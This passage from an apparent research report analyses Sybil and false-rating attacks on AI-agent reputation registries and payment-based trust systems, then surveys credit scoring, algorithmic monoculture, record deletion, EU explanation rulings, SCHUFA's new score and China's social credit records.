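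If scores measured quality, an agent's scores on different blockchains should agree to some extent, even if it served different customers on each. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between scores on the two chains was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

**Resistance to a few false ratings.** Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants to change the average to τ. A single new rating is enough if its value is

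(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. An attacker could bring that average to zero with a single rating of −1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The registry accepts values down to −10³⁸, so no realistic number of honest ratings protects an agent from this attack.

A reader can block it by ignoring values outside a fixed range, as some services built on the standard do. The attacker then has to submit several ratings at the maximum, vmax. The number needed to raise the average is

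n(τ − m)/(vmax − τ), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings that average 70 needs 4 × (90 − 70)/(100 − 90) = 8 perfect ratings to raise its average to 90. Most agents need far fewer because they have so little feedback. Using a maximum rating of 100, Xiong and colleagues found that one perfect rating would bring the median agent on each chain to 90, and that five or fewer would do so for 68% to 88% of agents.

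Destroying a high score takes fewer ratings than building one. An agent with 1,552 ratings that average 70 would need 3,104 perfect ratings to reach 90. The agent that averages 99.9 would fall below 90 after only 171 ratings of zero. At the median cost of a rating on Base, $0.0027, raising the first agent's score would cost about $8.40, and lowering the second's would cost about 46 cents.

Using the median instead of the average would protect against extreme values, since an attacker would have to supply about as many ratings as the honest reviewers did. But matching 1,552 honest ratings would still cost only about $4.20, so better statistics help only if each false identity is expensive.

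On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback has no proof of payment and no link to a completed task. Some reviewers might have been customers who didn't attach proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone with the kind of transfer that agents normally use there. Only 6.2% had. The test missed customers who paid by other means, but it also counted reviewers who had paid someone other than the agent they reviewed.

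The median cost of an attack that raises an agent's score above 90 is 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues compare the Base figure with what agents there earned. Among agents with at least one payment that the researchers could trace to them, the median total received was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack, and the mean was $16.74.

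This comparison shows that the attack is cheap, but not that it is profitable. An agent's past earnings are only a rough guide to what a false rating could bring in, and the researchers did not test whether buyers act on the scores. Attackers also do not seem to have used the most dramatic method, since the researchers found just 20 negative values, and nearly all of the 764 values above 100 were revenue figures.

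The designers could fairly object that they never meant anyone to rely on a plain average, and the standard warns against averaging everybody's feedback. A careful outside service could solve the first two problems by converting scales and capping values. The third is harder because the service can't recover evidence that reviewers never supplied, and without it false ratings remain easy to submit.

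### What a common funder proves

A new blockchain address can't pay fees until it receives some of that chain's currency. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding back through earlier funders to its origin. They flagged reviewers who shared an origin as likely Sybils, then removed their feedback to see what was left.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
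| Share of feedback they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

An attacker with many wallets has to fund them somehow, so a common funder is a reasonable clue that one party controls them, but not proof. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraw it to a new wallet. Because exchanges pay many customers from the same wallets, thousands of strangers can share a first funder. A company that pays its users' first fees could create the same false link. The researchers excluded smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, because these often serve many unrelated users. They do not mention excluding exchanges when they describe the method.

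Researchers could measure this problem by applying the rule to ordinary wallets that have never interacted with the registry. If it flagged 70% of them too, the 73.5% for Ethereum would mean very little.

The reviewers' behavior is better evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, and 73% of those records gave a score of exactly 70. These records made up about three quarters of all feedback on the chain. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. Strangers who happened to use the same exchange would be unlikely to produce either pattern. The Base case also shows that the rule can miss attackers, because it ignores funding that comes through smart contracts.

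Even automated feedback from a single operator is not necessarily fraudulent. A monitoring service that checks thousands of agents would also reuse the same tags and scores, and the older draft of the standard explicitly allowed for such "watch tower" services. Among agents that still had feedback after the removal, flagged reviewers had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. An attacker promoting agents would not usually lower their scores, although one trying to harm competitors might.

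Only 770 records on Base claim proof of payment, and flagged reviewers wrote 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed proof is no sign of honesty, since nobody checks it. But 669 of the 770 contain a code that matches a completed payment, so at least 612 of those by flagged reviewers do too. Attackers may have copied these codes from the public ledger or paid themselves, or the rule may have flagged real customers.

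The percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt. This is still a serious problem for a buyer, even if the reviews are honest, because the registry presents one operator's opinion as twenty opinions when that operator reviews from twenty wallets.

What a platform does with the flags also matters. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder. This would weaken attacks, but it would also treat honest people who used the same exchange as a single reviewer.

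### Ratings based on payments

They also recommend accepting feedback only with proof of a real transaction. Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label did not stop sellers from refunding the people who reviewed their products, and this kind of fraud is even easier on a blockchain. An attacker can pay its own agent from another wallet, get the money back and lose only the fees. A useful test has to check who received the money as well as whether somebody paid.

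In November 2026, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues published such a test in *Anduin*. Their method uses payment records rather than reviews. The records come from x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. They collected records of 66 million payments made over 157 days. The median payment was one cent, and the total was $6.1 million.

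Anduin rates a service separately for each buyer, starting from the services that buyer has already paid. Suppose you have paid a translation service $4 and are considering a summarising service you have never used. Two other buyers have used both. One paid each service $8, and the other paid each $1.

1. The strictest version treats payments as pipes of limited width and measures how much could flow from you, through the translation service and the other buyers, to the summarising service. The $4 you paid is the narrowest point, so the rating is 4.
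2. A second version counts each fellow customer separately. The first adds 4, limited by your own payment, and the second adds 1, which gives a rating of 5.
3. A third version multiplies your $4 by the number of fellow customers and lets them share the result. That makes $8 available, all of which can flow, so the rating is 8.

Now suppose the summarising service is a fraud with no real customers. Its owner can send a million dollars back and forth between false buyers and the service, but its rating for you stays at zero because none of those buyers has paid the translation service. The false rating cannot exceed what the attacker has paid to services you already use, so a rating of 5 requires paying at least $5 to those services, and that money goes to somebody else. Using a thousand false buyers instead of one doesn't change this limit and only adds fees.

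This guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker doesn't control any service you already use. A patient attacker could get around this by running a cheap, useful service for a few months. The second is that no honest buyer has paid the fraudulent service. Ramji and colleagues argue that such a payment would reflect genuine service, but a customer who pays and gets nothing leaves the same record as a satisfied one. Repeat purchases would help distinguish the two, but 51% of the buyer–service pairs in the data had only one payment.

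Anduin also has no way to record a complaint. A cheated customer can stop paying, but the old payment still counts until it leaves the 90-day window. Anduin makes it expensive to fake popularity, but this helps less if a cheat can attract real customers by advertising.

### How well Anduin predicts and what an attack costs

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings by using payments up to 21 June 2026 to predict which new service each buyer would pay next. The test included 813 suitable buyers, each choosing from an average of 381 candidate services. They also calculated the lowest cost of pushing a fraudulent service up every buyer's list.

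| Rating rule | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Spending by fellow customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin, strictest version | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, customers counted separately | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, pooled version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

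The pooled version predicts about as well as counting fellow customers and costs 23 times as much to attack. Weighting payments differently raises its accuracy to 23.6%, but the attack costs are for the weighting shown here. The strictest version is the least useful of the three because so many services reach the buyer's limit and tie.

The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in 90 days. An attacker who could then capture more than a fifth of similar spending would make a profit. Large buyers are more exposed than the average buyer. The biggest spent $12,612, and taking first place on its list would cost $291, or 2.3% of its spending.

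The cost also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, because one payment to a popular service raises the attacker's rating with all of that service's customers. Reaching the 79 biggest buyers costs $5,490, and reaching the other 734 as well adds only $2,769. The attacker may recover some of the money, since those payments buy real services that it could use or resell. A company that already spends heavily on popular services could promote a fraudulent service for little more than the fees.

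The prediction test shows that Anduin can predict which services buyers will choose, but buyers may choose bad services, so the test doesn't measure quality. The sample of 813 buyers is also unusual. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day data paid anybody in the following 30 days, and the sample includes only those whose first new service in that period already had at least two customers. Some of the buyers may also be fake, since creating them is so cheap.

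Ramji and colleagues propose using payments partly because ratings are scarce, citing Xiong and colleagues for a total of fewer than 4,000. But Xiong and colleagues' figures add up to 155,300 ratings on the three chains. Ethereum has 3,058 of these, so the lower number may refer only to that chain. Payments are still an attractive source of evidence, mainly because so few ratings come with proof of a transaction.

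### Limiting what buyers can lose

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, limits how much money buyers can put at risk. Each agent extends to others a fixed amount of trust, measured in money. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust remains along one or more paths from the buyer to the seller.

1. When the buyer pays, the system reserves that amount of trust on every link along the path, so that no other payment can use it.
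2. If the buyer is satisfied, the reserved trust becomes available again and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount of the payment.
3. If the buyer complains, the reserved trust is permanently lost.
4. If the buyer does not respond in time, the reserved trust becomes available again and no new trust forms.

Suppose honest agents trust a group of attackers with $20 in total. The attackers can create 10,000 false identities and declare unlimited trust in one another, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to cross the links that add up to $20. In the researchers' simulations, buyers who relied on a simple count of positive ratings could lose more with every false identity, while the possible loss with AgentValve stayed at the original limit.

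AgentValve can therefore respond to bad service, which Anduin cannot. But it limits only the losses possible at any one moment, so buyers can lose more over time. If they notice a fraud only after the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. A seller can also build up trust with many small, honest sales before one large theft, as an eBay seller could.

Attackers can also exploit complaints. A malicious buyer can pay honest sellers, falsely complain and destroy the trust between other honest agents along the path. Capping path length limits this damage but also blocks honest payments. Zhang and colleagues measured this in a network of 1,055 agents built from real Ethereum transactions.

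| Longest path allowed | Most paths per payment | Test payments that succeeded | Most trust an attacker can destroy per $1 paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 links | 1 | 13% | $1 |
| 6 links | 4 | 41% | $5 |
| 10 links | 8 | 50% | $9 |

Even with no limit on paths, 44% of the test payments would have failed because the network didn't contain enough trust to carry them. In a larger artificial network with six links per agent, nearly all payments succeeded under the loosest limits. A mature market might be more like this larger network, but before the market matured, AgentValve would turn away many honest sellers.

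The fees are another obstacle. Approving a simple payment on Ethereum costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $20 job, but the median x402 payment in the Anduin data was one cent.

### The cost to honest newcomers

A newcomer to the ERC-8004 registry has a blank record, like most registered agents. Creating a new identity is cheap, so buyers have the same reason to distrust newcomers as they had on eBay. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to combine an agent's identities on several blockchains, would make some records harder to escape. Penalties would stay with the combined identity even after the owner unlinked the chain where they occurred. Mistaken penalties would stay too, and a cheat might still escape by creating a completely new combined identity.

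Anduin gives a new service no rating, rather than a low one, until somebody who shares a supplier with the buyer has paid that service. It also can't recommend anything to new buyers until they have paid for something. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a list of approved services. Whoever maintains that list would decide which services get their first customers, which would bring back some of the central control that an open market was supposed to avoid.

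AgentValve lets new sellers buy starting trust. This trust comes from TrustRoots, a few agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and each can offer a limited amount. A seller who pays a nonrefundable $5 fee gets $5 of trust and can accept jobs worth up to $5. A cheat who steals $5 and gets a complaint has gained nothing after the fee, while an honest seller can keep using the trust and earn more of it from each satisfied customer.

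This is much like the entry charge that would deter cheap pseudonyms on eBay, and both burden honest newcomers too. To take a $500 job, a new seller would first have to pay a $500 fee or complete a hundred $5 jobs. If the TrustRoots have already given out all the trust they set aside, the seller has to wait to buy any.

A new service on Anduin can unofficially make itself visible to other buyers by creating a few buyers of its own, having them pay popular services, and then having them pay the new service. An honest newcomer who did this would use the same method as an attacker, at the same cost.

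## Consumer credit scoring

A person applying for a first loan, like a newly registered AI agent, has no record that others can check. For people who have borrowed before, banks, phone companies and shops tell a credit bureau how they pay. The bureau keeps a file on each person and uses it to calculate a score that predicts how likely that person is to fall behind. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known bureau, has data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations.

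### How lending differs from the donation game

When a repayment falls due, a borrower is in the same position as the donor in the game. Repaying takes money now, and the reward comes later from other lenders who see the record. As on eBay, nobody thinks worse of a lender for refusing a bad risk. Unlike players in the game, lenders can also use the courts to force some borrowers to pay.

A bad reputation is harder to recover from in lending than in the donation game. Borrowers can show that they repay only after somebody lends to them, so being refused a loan also denies them a chance to show that they would have repaid it.

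A score also predicts conduct without measuring blame. Missed payments lower it whether the borrower cheated or lost a job, and the prediction relies partly on what other people did. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how the credit bureau SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has.

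Lenders can profit by refusing many people who would repay. Suppose a €1,000 loan earns €100 if the borrower repays and loses €400 if not. The lender makes money on average only when the chance of default is below 20%. If a score accurately gives a hundred applicants a 25% chance of defaulting and the lender refuses them all, it turns away about 75 people who would have repaid.

### Whether a register makes people repay

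Brown and Zehnder (2007), in *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, set up laboratory credit markets in which nobody could force borrowers to repay. For each of two kinds of market, they compared a version with a public credit register to one without.

In the first market, borrowers and lenders could not build up relationships. Without a register, the market collapsed because lenders "rightly" feared default, as Brown and Zehnder put it. With a register, repayment rose substantially, since borrowers expected a good record to bring them more loans. In the second market, borrowers and lenders could choose to deal with each other repeatedly, and the register made almost no difference to repayment because borrowers already had a reason to treat their own lender well. As in the RepuNet experiment, reputation added little where direct reciprocity was available.

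Real borrowers also respond to being on record, at least when someone reminds them. In *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, Liao, Martin and Wang ran two field experiments in which they warned some borrowers about credit reporting. The warnings cut default rates by 3.7 to 7 percentage points. They also made people 4.1 points more likely to take up a loan, and they reduced defaults by about as much when they came after the borrower had taken the loan, so they changed how people behaved rather than who borrowed. A credit bureau loses some of this effect if borrowers are not told that it is tracking them.

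### Applicants with thin files

A thin credit file contains few loans or only a short history. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit records for 50 million people and found that US credit scores predict less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so they looked at whether those applicants repaid other loans, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, defaults on such loans were closely related to defaults on mortgages.

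The main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who repaid. This chance was 7% to 9% lower for the two disadvantaged groups.

Blattner and Nelson found that differences in the length, variety and default history of credit files accounted for roughly half of the gap. They also tested whether the scoring formula was at fault, for example because the law forbids using race in it. Neither training separate models for each group nor giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training reduced the gap much, even with advanced machine learning and hundreds of variables.

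Most of the rest was among people with no default on file. Their first default may be less likely to reach a bureau, or insecure incomes may make it harder to predict. Adding records of payday loans, which traditional bureaus often lack, did not help. This limits how much AI can be expected to improve predictions, because a better model cannot recover unrecorded information, and extra data does not always supply it.

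Lenders who know that a score is noisy give it less weight. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender's estimate of an applicant lies between the average for the applicant's group and the applicant's own score. If true reliability has a variance of 1 within the group and the noise in the score has a variance of v, the estimate moves from the average towards the score by the fraction

1/(1 + v).

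Suppose v is 1 for most applicants, so the estimate moves halfway from their group's average to their score. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, which makes v = 4.84, so their estimate moves only 17% of the way. If a lender approves people whose estimated reliability is at least 0.3 above their group's average, most applicants need a score 0.6 above that average, while minority applicants need one 1.75 above theirs.

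Noise in credit scores can also help an applicant if lenders would approve an average member of the applicant's group. But lenders approved only about 35% of the minority and low-income applicants, compared with more than half of the others.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would raise approvals of minority applicants by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the approval gap. Nearly half of that gain would come from lenders no longer refusing people they should have approved. For low-income applicants, the gap would shrink by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders would also identify bad risks they now approve by mistake. The low-income estimate is less certain because the natural experiment behind it had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

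These disparities can arise without prejudice by lenders. Among borrowers whom banks only just approved, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of non-minority borrowers defaulted, so banks seem to have held both groups to about the same standard. But the effect is self-reinforcing, because someone who can't borrow adds nothing to their credit file, which leaves the next lender with just as little information.

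### Who gains from machine learning

Better models may improve predictions for everyone, even if they can't close the gap in precision. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared a traditional statistical model with machine learning for predicting defaults on US mortgages. It found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning.

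Borrowers can be worse off under a better model and still get a loan. According to a summary of *Predictably Unequal?*, by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, machine learning would probably increase approvals in every group, but average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

Suppose a simple credit model gives 100 people a 10% chance of default, and the lender charges them all the same rate. A better model estimates a 5% chance for half of them and a 15% chance for the other half, so the first 50 now pay less and the others pay more. If one ethnic group has 30 of its 40 members in the riskier half, that group pays more on average, even though the new model is more accurate about each of them. Some people rejected under the old model also qualify for a loan under the new one.

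Fuster and colleagues consider two ways a model could produce such a result. It could capture more complicated relationships between the permitted variables and default, or it could use those variables to infer an excluded characteristic, such as race. A rule that only removes race from the data does not prevent either.

### People without a file or a score

In 2015, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that 25.9 million American adults, or 11.0%, had no credit file in December 2010. The figure became a standard reference. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) lowered the estimate to 13.5 million, or 5.8%.

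The original sample left out people whose files contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the bureau counted them as having no file. The 2015 study also made a smaller mistake in the opposite direction by treating a file as a credit history even if it contained only lenders' enquiries.

| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
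| No file | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| File but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction mostly moved people from the first row to the second, which makes little difference to somebody applying to a lender that requires a score. It lowered the estimated share of people without a score in 2010 only from about 19% to 18%. That share then fell to 12.5%, or roughly 32 million people, by 2020.

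National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB* reported at the time that the original study also found that about 15% of Black and Hispanic consumers had no credit file, compared with 9% of white consumers. Those percentages come from the faulty sample, and the 2025 correction left the new breakdown by race for later work. The bureau's mistake is a modest example of a shared error, since for ten years everyone who cited the study repeated it.

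### How one mistake becomes a hundred refusals

Suppose 10,000 people who would all repay a loan each apply to 100 lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 1% of them. The lenders might make their mistakes independently, or they might all consult one record that is wrong about 1% of people. The results in each case would be as follows.

| | Independent mistakes | One common record |
|---|---|---|
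| Wrongful refusals in total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People with at least one wrongful refusal | about 6,340 | 100 |
| People refused by every lender | none | 100 |

Each lender is right 99% of the time whether lenders make independent mistakes or share a common record, so a test of accuracy would not distinguish the two cases. When mistakes are independent, an applicant is wrongly rejected by one lender on average and can try another. The chance that two lenders in a row are wrong is one in 10,000. With a common record, all 100 lenders wrongly reject the same 100 people, however often they apply. The agreement that shuts these people out also makes discriminators stable in the models of private opinions.

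Most real markets are somewhere in between. If half of each lender's mistakes came from the common record and half from its own checks, about 50 people would be shut out. Lenders who look at other evidence can therefore protect applicants from errors in the score. Blattner and Nelson found signs of this in the mortgage market. When they removed from their model everything lenders knew apart from the score, wrongful refusals became more unequal between groups.

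If a common record contains a mistake about someone, a single correction fixes it everywhere, whereas with a hundred separate files the person might have to correct each one. But a common record helps in this way only if the person learns of the mistake and the bureau agrees to fix it.

### When everyone uses the same model

Lenders that buy the same model, or train their own on the same data, can make the same errors even if they don't share records. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, showed that monoculture can make decisions worse overall even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

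The argument concerns employers. In a small example, two employers each want to hire one of three candidates, one excellent and two weak, and they choose in random order. An algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, while each employer, judging independently, does so 52% of the time. When a ranking is wrong, the excellent candidate is equally likely to be second or third.

| | Somebody hires the excellent candidate | Employer A does | Employer B does |
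|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 83% | 41% | 41% |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 86% | 47% | 39% |
| Both use the algorithm | 80% | 40% | 40% |

Each employer gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but when both use it, both do slightly worse than if neither had. Sharing a ranking prevents either employer from noticing a candidate the other overlooked, as it could with separate judgement. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, and the loss occurs even without a shock or faulty update.

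The loss in the example is small, and it may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a hiring market where employers receive advice, and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But if every lender rejects the same hundred people, overall welfare may barely change even though the effect on those people may be disastrous.

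Bommasani and colleagues studied this second problem in 2022. They calculated the ratio between the share of people whom every decision-maker fails and the share expected if the failures were independent. If two lenders are each wrong about 1% of people and their errors are independent, both will fail 0.01% of people. If they use the same record, both fail 1%, so the ratio is 100. In their experiments, training models on the same data reliably raised this ratio. A lender that builds its own model from the same credit files may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

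Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systematic exclusion. Whether it does depends partly on what it replaces. Human lenders were never independent either. If a hundred bank managers all distrusted the same 3% of good applicants, a common model that was wrong about 1% of them would shut out fewer people. The table of 10,000 applicants assumes that lenders without a common record would judge independently, which is the most favourable case for variety.

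Hedden and Raghavan also find that concerns about people's agency give reasons both for and against using a single rule. A single published rule is easier to learn and plan around than a hundred secret ones, but a person who can't satisfy it has no alternative.

### What happens when the record forgets

Unlike the reputations in the models, a credit file keeps records of old defaults for years unless somebody deletes them. Deleting these records helps people who have changed and people whose default was a mistake, but makes it harder for lenders to recognise those who will default again.

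In 2012 Chile's government forced credit bureaus to stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people who had owed relatively small amounts. They made up 21% of the country's adults and about 67% of borrowers in default, according to *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, one version of the main study of the policy.

Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, used machine learning to predict each borrower's risk with and without the deleted default records. Deletion made defaulters look safer and people who had never defaulted look riskier, because lenders could no longer tell them apart. Both effects were largest for poorer people with short borrowing histories. Borrowing rose 11.8% among those who now looked safer and fell 6.4% among those who now looked riskier. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%, because the second group had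 accounted for much more of it.

Suppose 100 people have short credit histories. Eighty have never defaulted and each have a 5% chance of defaulting, while the other twenty have a past default and a 30% chance. If lenders can no longer see past defaults, all 100 look like a 10% risk. The twenty gain a great deal, but the eighty look twice as risky as they are. In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, concludes more generally that restricting information often hurts the kind of people it is meant to help.

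Evidence from the United States is more favorable to erasing old records. US bureaus remove the flag that marks a past bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that removing the flag transfers about $19 million a year to previously bankrupt borrowers and reduces total welfare by about $598,000, or about three cents for each dollar they gain.

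A separate purge in 2017 removed public records other than bankruptcies from US credit files. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that people whose records disappeared gained, and that credit also shifted among people who had never had one. Lenders could no longer see who had a record, so they seem to have relied more on how common records were among similar borrowers.

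| What disappeared | Who gained | Who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Small defaults in Chile, 2012 | Past defaulters, who looked safer | People without a default, especially poorer ones with short histories |
| Old bankruptcy flags in the US | Previously bankrupt borrowers, by about $19 million a year | Other borrowers, who help to cover the higher risk |
| Other US public records, 2017 | People with a deleted record, whose card limits rose 6% | People without a record in parts of the market where records were common |

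Timing probably explains part of the difference between the results for Chile and for US bankruptcy flags. Chile simultaneously deleted the default records of most borrowers in default, whereas a US flag disappears after many years, when it should be less informative about the borrower. The studies also measure different outcomes, borrowing in one case and welfare in the other, though Liberman and colleagues do estimate a welfare loss in Chile using a model.

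Old records matter most when people use them for a purpose they don't suit. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* found that removing a bankruptcy flag greatly increased people's credit limits and borrowing but hardly changed their employment or earnings. The flags predicted trouble with credit but not performance at work. An employer who rejects applicants over an old bankruptcy would therefore exclude them without learning anything useful about them.

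To deter default, a bad credit record must last long enough to cost the borrower more than they save by not repaying. Suppose that default saves a borrower €1,000 and that a bad record costs them €400 a year in more expensive credit. A three-year record would cost them €1,200 and make default unprofitable, but an 18-month record would cost only €600. Keeping the record for ten years would deter this borrower little more, but would exclude them from affordable credit for much longer. Even a three-year record would not deter a default caused by illness.

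German courts have accepted periods of about this length. heise online's *Credit data storage* reports a case in which SCHUFA still described a person as a "very critical" risk after they had paid three debts up to 21 months late. The Federal Court of Justice approved, as a general balance of interests, rules that let bureaus keep settled debts on file for three years. The period is 18 months for a single debt paid within 100 days of being reported, if the file contains no insolvency or similar entry. People with special circumstances can argue for a shorter period.

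Deleting the entry sooner would make credit scores somewhat less accurate. A Munich appeal court accepted in its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 05.08.2025* (OLG München, 2025) that a settled default still significantly raises the risk of a new one three years later. So the three-year limit discards useful information, which the courts have accepted to let people start again.

### The right to an explanation

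People can only challenge a mistake if they know who made it. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

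This left OQ with no one to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA could say it had not made the decision and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

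EU data protection law forbids such decisions unless one of three exceptions applies:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- a law allows it and protects the person's rights
- the person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the result and have a human review the case.

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information the firm later gave her showed very good credit, which contradicted that assessment. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

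The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests explaining a credit decision by telling applicants how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a firm might say that an applicant would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one. Giving her a formula is not enough, because few people could understand it, and neither is describing every step of the decision. If the firm considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must show that part to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant can see.

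Such an explanation would expose many errors in a file. It would help less when a score is noisy because the file is thin, since every entry may be correct. Getting one can also take years. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018 and waited five years for the EU ruling. The Austrian customer won a final judgment in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in 2025. Few people would pursue a case that long over a €10 phone contract, and a bureau could lose the occasional case without changing how it treats everyone else.

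### Germany's new score

SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026. The old method used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*. The new one uses twelve, all published, and PwC Legal explains that people can in principle calculate their own score. Much research, by contrast, has gone into more complex models.

Before the change, each enquiry from a lender also counted against the applicant, so comparing several offers could lower a person's score. SCHUFA now treats enquiries within 28 days as one. This also matters for shared error, because trying another lender is a poor remedy if each attempt makes the next refusal more likely.

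Complaints continued after the rule was published. vzbv examined cases that people brought to German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Many of these people said their score had dropped when the system changed, although their finances had not changed. One man with more than €300,000 available and no debts objected to a score of 695. Others lost points for moving house or for switching to a cheaper bank or phone company. The advice centres select striking cases, so these can't show how common such problems are.

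Some complaints suggest that understanding a rule is only limited help to people who can't meet it. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated normal facts about young people as risks. He can learn that an older credit card and a longer stay at one address would help him, but he can only wait for both. Another person found an error in the recorded age of their address, and SCHUFA would correct it only if they paid for an official certificate.

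A person with savings and no loans may also be a safe borrower whom the score does not identify as one. This thin-file problem affects some rich people as well as poor ones, though someone with €300,000 seldom needs the loan.

The new score also replaces six scores for industries such as banking, telecommunications and online retail. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reported that about a quarter of the companies using those industry scores had switched, and that about half of all customers were expected to do so by the end of 2026. Until the rest switch, a person whom the new formula misjudges may still find a company that uses an old one. After that, the same twelve criteria could count against them at banks, phone companies and online shops.

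## China's social credit records

In China, a person who ignores a court judgment can lose the right to fly, take the fastest trains or send a child to an expensive private school. These penalties are part of what the government calls the social credit system. Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) explain in *China's Social Credit System in 2021* that the government wanted digital files that document whether people and companies obey the law, and never planned to give every citizen a score. No national score exists, though many people outside China believe that each citizen has one that rises and falls with their behaviour.

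According to Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, national documents never define "social credit", though in practice the term mostly means meeting legal obligations. Courts, regulators, cities and companies have built very different records under that name.

### Five kinds of record and how much AI they use

| Record | Who keeps it | Whom it covers | How it reaches a verdict |
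|---|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | Courts | People and firms that disobey judgments | A court decides, and software distributes the entry |
| Regulators' files and lists | Tax, food, labour and other agencies | Mostly firms | Officials apply written criteria |
| City schemes | 19 of about 330 cities | Residents | Officials record conduct and attach rewards or penalties, in some cities through points |
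| Credit register | The central bank | Borrowers | Lenders read a file of past loans |
| Sesame Credit | Ant Group, an affiliate of the retailer Alibaba | Customers who sign up | Algorithms calculate a score |

Only Sesame Credit clearly depends on machine prediction. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* describes such commercial systems as using algorithms to predict creditworthiness. Regulators refused Sesame Credit an official licence, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a commentary by Vincent Brussee. Brussee calls the government's own system "lowly digitalized, highly fragmented", as quoted in Pekingnology's *Central bank report on the credit information system since 2017*.

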